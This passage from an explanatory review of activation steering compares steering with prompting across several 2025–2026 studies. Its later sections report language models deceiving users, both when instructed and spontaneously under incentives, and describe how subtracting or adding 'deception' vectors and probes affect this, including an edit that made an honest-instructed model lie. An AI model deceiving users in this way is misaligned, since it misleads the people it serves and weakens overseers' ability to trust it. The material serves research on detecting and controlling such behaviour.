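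*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods on the same two models. It also measured side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No method that edits activations had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater side effects. The averaged difference did poorly on both measures. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. A prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01.

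When Yang and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the averaged vectors still added the concept as strongly as in English, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. These vectors do need little data, since they kept a relatively large part of their effect with only a few examples. Both models date from 2024, so even this comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

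### The Gemini project

Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried steering on much larger models at Google DeepMind. Averaged activation differences had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that they didn't work on Gemini 1.5. The team therefore used BiDPO, which trains a vector so that adding it makes correct answers more probable and subtracting it makes them less probable. Applying the vector was still as simple as in the maze experiment, but finding it required training instead of just subtracting activations.

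They trained the vector on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They compared it with putting the same questions and answers in the prompt, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute than full fine-tuning. Google updated the model partway through the project.

| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
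|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The vector worked about as well on the second version as on the first, but prompting gained 4 percentage points on the first version and 20 on the second. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt, a weakness that the vector had made up for and the update removed.

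Other encouraging results disappeared. On the first version, the vector had seemed to help the model recognise made-up answers in a second benchmark, but the team later found that the labels for right and wrong were reversed. An internal client who had strongly preferred the steered model later strongly preferred the prompted one. The team also began to doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, because the vector might only have taught the model to spot patterns in the questions. They ended the project and called the result "largely negative".

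*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a speculative forum post, raises the further possibility that larger models will come to resist steering. It compares this with models' growing awareness of being tested, which went from first signs to a serious problem in about a year and a half. The post calls for better experiments on larger models, and says that more elaborate edits, such as removing individual features, still seem to work on the most advanced Claude models.

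### Persona vectors and more precise edits

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, come closer to the properties Turner had in mind. Each is the average difference between a model's activations when its instructions encourage a trait and its activations when they discourage it. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte tested such vectors on three open models, using the traits "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating". Language models scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

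Stronger steering increases the trait but reduces coherence, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at equal coherence. When steered responses were as coherent as prompted ones, they scored 29, 30 and 35 for the trait on the three models, while prompted responses scored 92, 96 and 72. Stronger steering raised the vectors' scores to 46, 50 and 75 but brought coherence down to 80. The vectors can clearly change traits that matter for alignment, but they reduce coherence more than a prompt does.

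To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte ran the model on the same response with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other, much as the maze team had done with and without cheese. The difference was large at some tokens and tiny at others, whereas a persona vector is added at the same strength to every token. They then trained a method that imitates the prompt's effect at every layer and sets the strength of the edit separately for each token. At equal coherence, it scored 93, 96 and 84 on the three models, about one point better than prompting on the first two and 12 points better on the third.

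Varying the strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because fixed vectors trained the same way, one for each layer, scored 96, 91 and 84. Trained fixed vectors can evidently rival a prompt when added at enough layers. A plain difference vector added at one layer does much worse.

The new method also beat prompting on AxBench, by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger model. Yang and colleagues found that this advantage came with greater side effects.

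Difference vectors may be more useful alongside a prompt than in place of one. Heyman and Vandeputte reran an earlier method that uses averaged differences to make models follow formatting instructions. Alone, the vector worked 20 to 39 per cent of the time, far less often than a written instruction. Adding the vector to the instruction raised success from 72.5 to 81.7 per cent on one model and from 66.8 to 79.0 on another, with smaller gains on the other two. Coherence fell by up to five points.

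Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edited fewer activations. They had Llama 2 answer yes-or-no questions and steered one attention head, whose output is 128 numbers. The unedited model was right 70.5 per cent of the time, and steering all 128 numbers with the best earlier method raised this to 73.7. Steering a single number raised it to 74.5, and steering four helpful ones raised it further. Adding two harmful ones made the result worse.

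This is similar to channel 55, where changing one activation often redirected the mouse. But Feng and colleagues tried 32 of the 128 numbers one at a time, and the best of 32 will look good partly by luck. Their full method instead chooses numbers that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, for good answers than for bad ones. It edits at most 100 numbers and outperformed earlier steering methods on their tasks. It may not suit other uses. Yang and colleagues also tested it, but it doesn't appear in their comparison across languages, which leaves out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1.

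### Subtracting deception

Turner hoped to subtract deception from an AI system, and for that use it matters less that difference vectors can do worse than prompts. A model that is deceiving people may not obey a prompt to be honest, so editing its activations could be valuable even if the method works less well for other purposes.

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested difference vectors on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each scenario gave the model a fact, and a user then asked about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive the user or to be honest. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, so any deception was spontaneous. For each kind of scenario, Luikham computed the average difference in activations between deceptive and honest cases and subtracted it at 14 layers. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for fabrication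 (false statements) and for omission (leaving out the truth).

| Deception score | Unsteered | Instructed vector subtracted | Spontaneous vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

The large drops in the first two rows are less surprising, because the instructed vector comes from prompts that differ in whether they tell the model to deceive. Subtracting it may partly cancel that instruction, as subtracting the cheese vector cancels the effect of the cheese. The spontaneous scenarios contain no such instruction, so the fall in omission from 49.7 to 17.4 is better evidence that the edit affects something more general. Unlike the cheese vector, the instructed vector also had a large effect when added. It made a model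 with instructions to be honest deceive the user.

Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham also analysed separately the scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated something. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97 per cent of these responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86 per cent honest, which matches 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. The gap between these results and those for random vectors is large, but random vectors still made 35 per cent honest on average, so much of the fabrication was evidently easy to disrupt.

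The most effective vectors came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model responds. The instructed and spontaneous vectors taken from that token were almost unrelated at a layer slightly above the edited ones, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Yet subtracting either one reduced deception, so the results don't point to a single quantity of "deceptiveness" that one can subtract. Probes at the same token predicted whether spontaneous deception would follow with 53 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. As in AxBench, the best place for detection differed from the best place for control.

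Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, found an even wider gap between detection and control. A probe for lying trained on one family of models also worked on two others. But when Nyoma subtracted the deception direction while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a far smaller model than Luikham's, was lying, the model told the truth in none of eight cases. Adding the direction to honest runs produced incoherent text instead of lies. With only eight cases, a method that works 30 per cent of the time would still fail every time in about one in 17 such tests. Still, a result like Luikham's would be very unlikely if the two edits were equally effective.

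In all such work, it is hard to tell a dishonest answer from a mistaken one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses the MASK benchmark, which compares the view a model gives under neutral conditions with what it says under pressure. The paper applies an honesty vector across many layers, most strongly at one depth and more weakly on either side. This made six of seven open models more honest than they were with no steering or with steering at a single layer.

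None of these measurements establishes that the edit changed the model's disposition to deceive. They score what the model writes while the edit is active, and since the weights stay the same, the old behaviour returns once the edit stops. Even during the edit, a lower score could mean that the model no longer aims to mislead the user, or just that it is more likely to state the facts in its prompt, whatever its aim.

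### From statements to actions

Scoring a model's actions instead of how honest it sounds would help distinguish these explanations. *The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a way to do this with language models that reason before acting in simple text environments. In one environment, the model guides an explorer through a maze and can send them away from the shortest path. In another, it advises an investor and can recommend whichever option pays the adviser more.

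The experimenters look for the sentence in the model's reasoning where the decision to deceive appears. They subtract the average activations over such sentences from the honest average, and add the difference at selected attention heads while the model reasons. The environment's rules determine whether the action was deceptive, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text.

An edit that only made the model sound honest would fail this test, but one that changed the model's beliefs could still pass. A deceptive guide with a false belief about which path is shortest might send the explorer the right way by mistake. To rule this out, the experimenters would also have to check that the steered model can still identify the shortest path.
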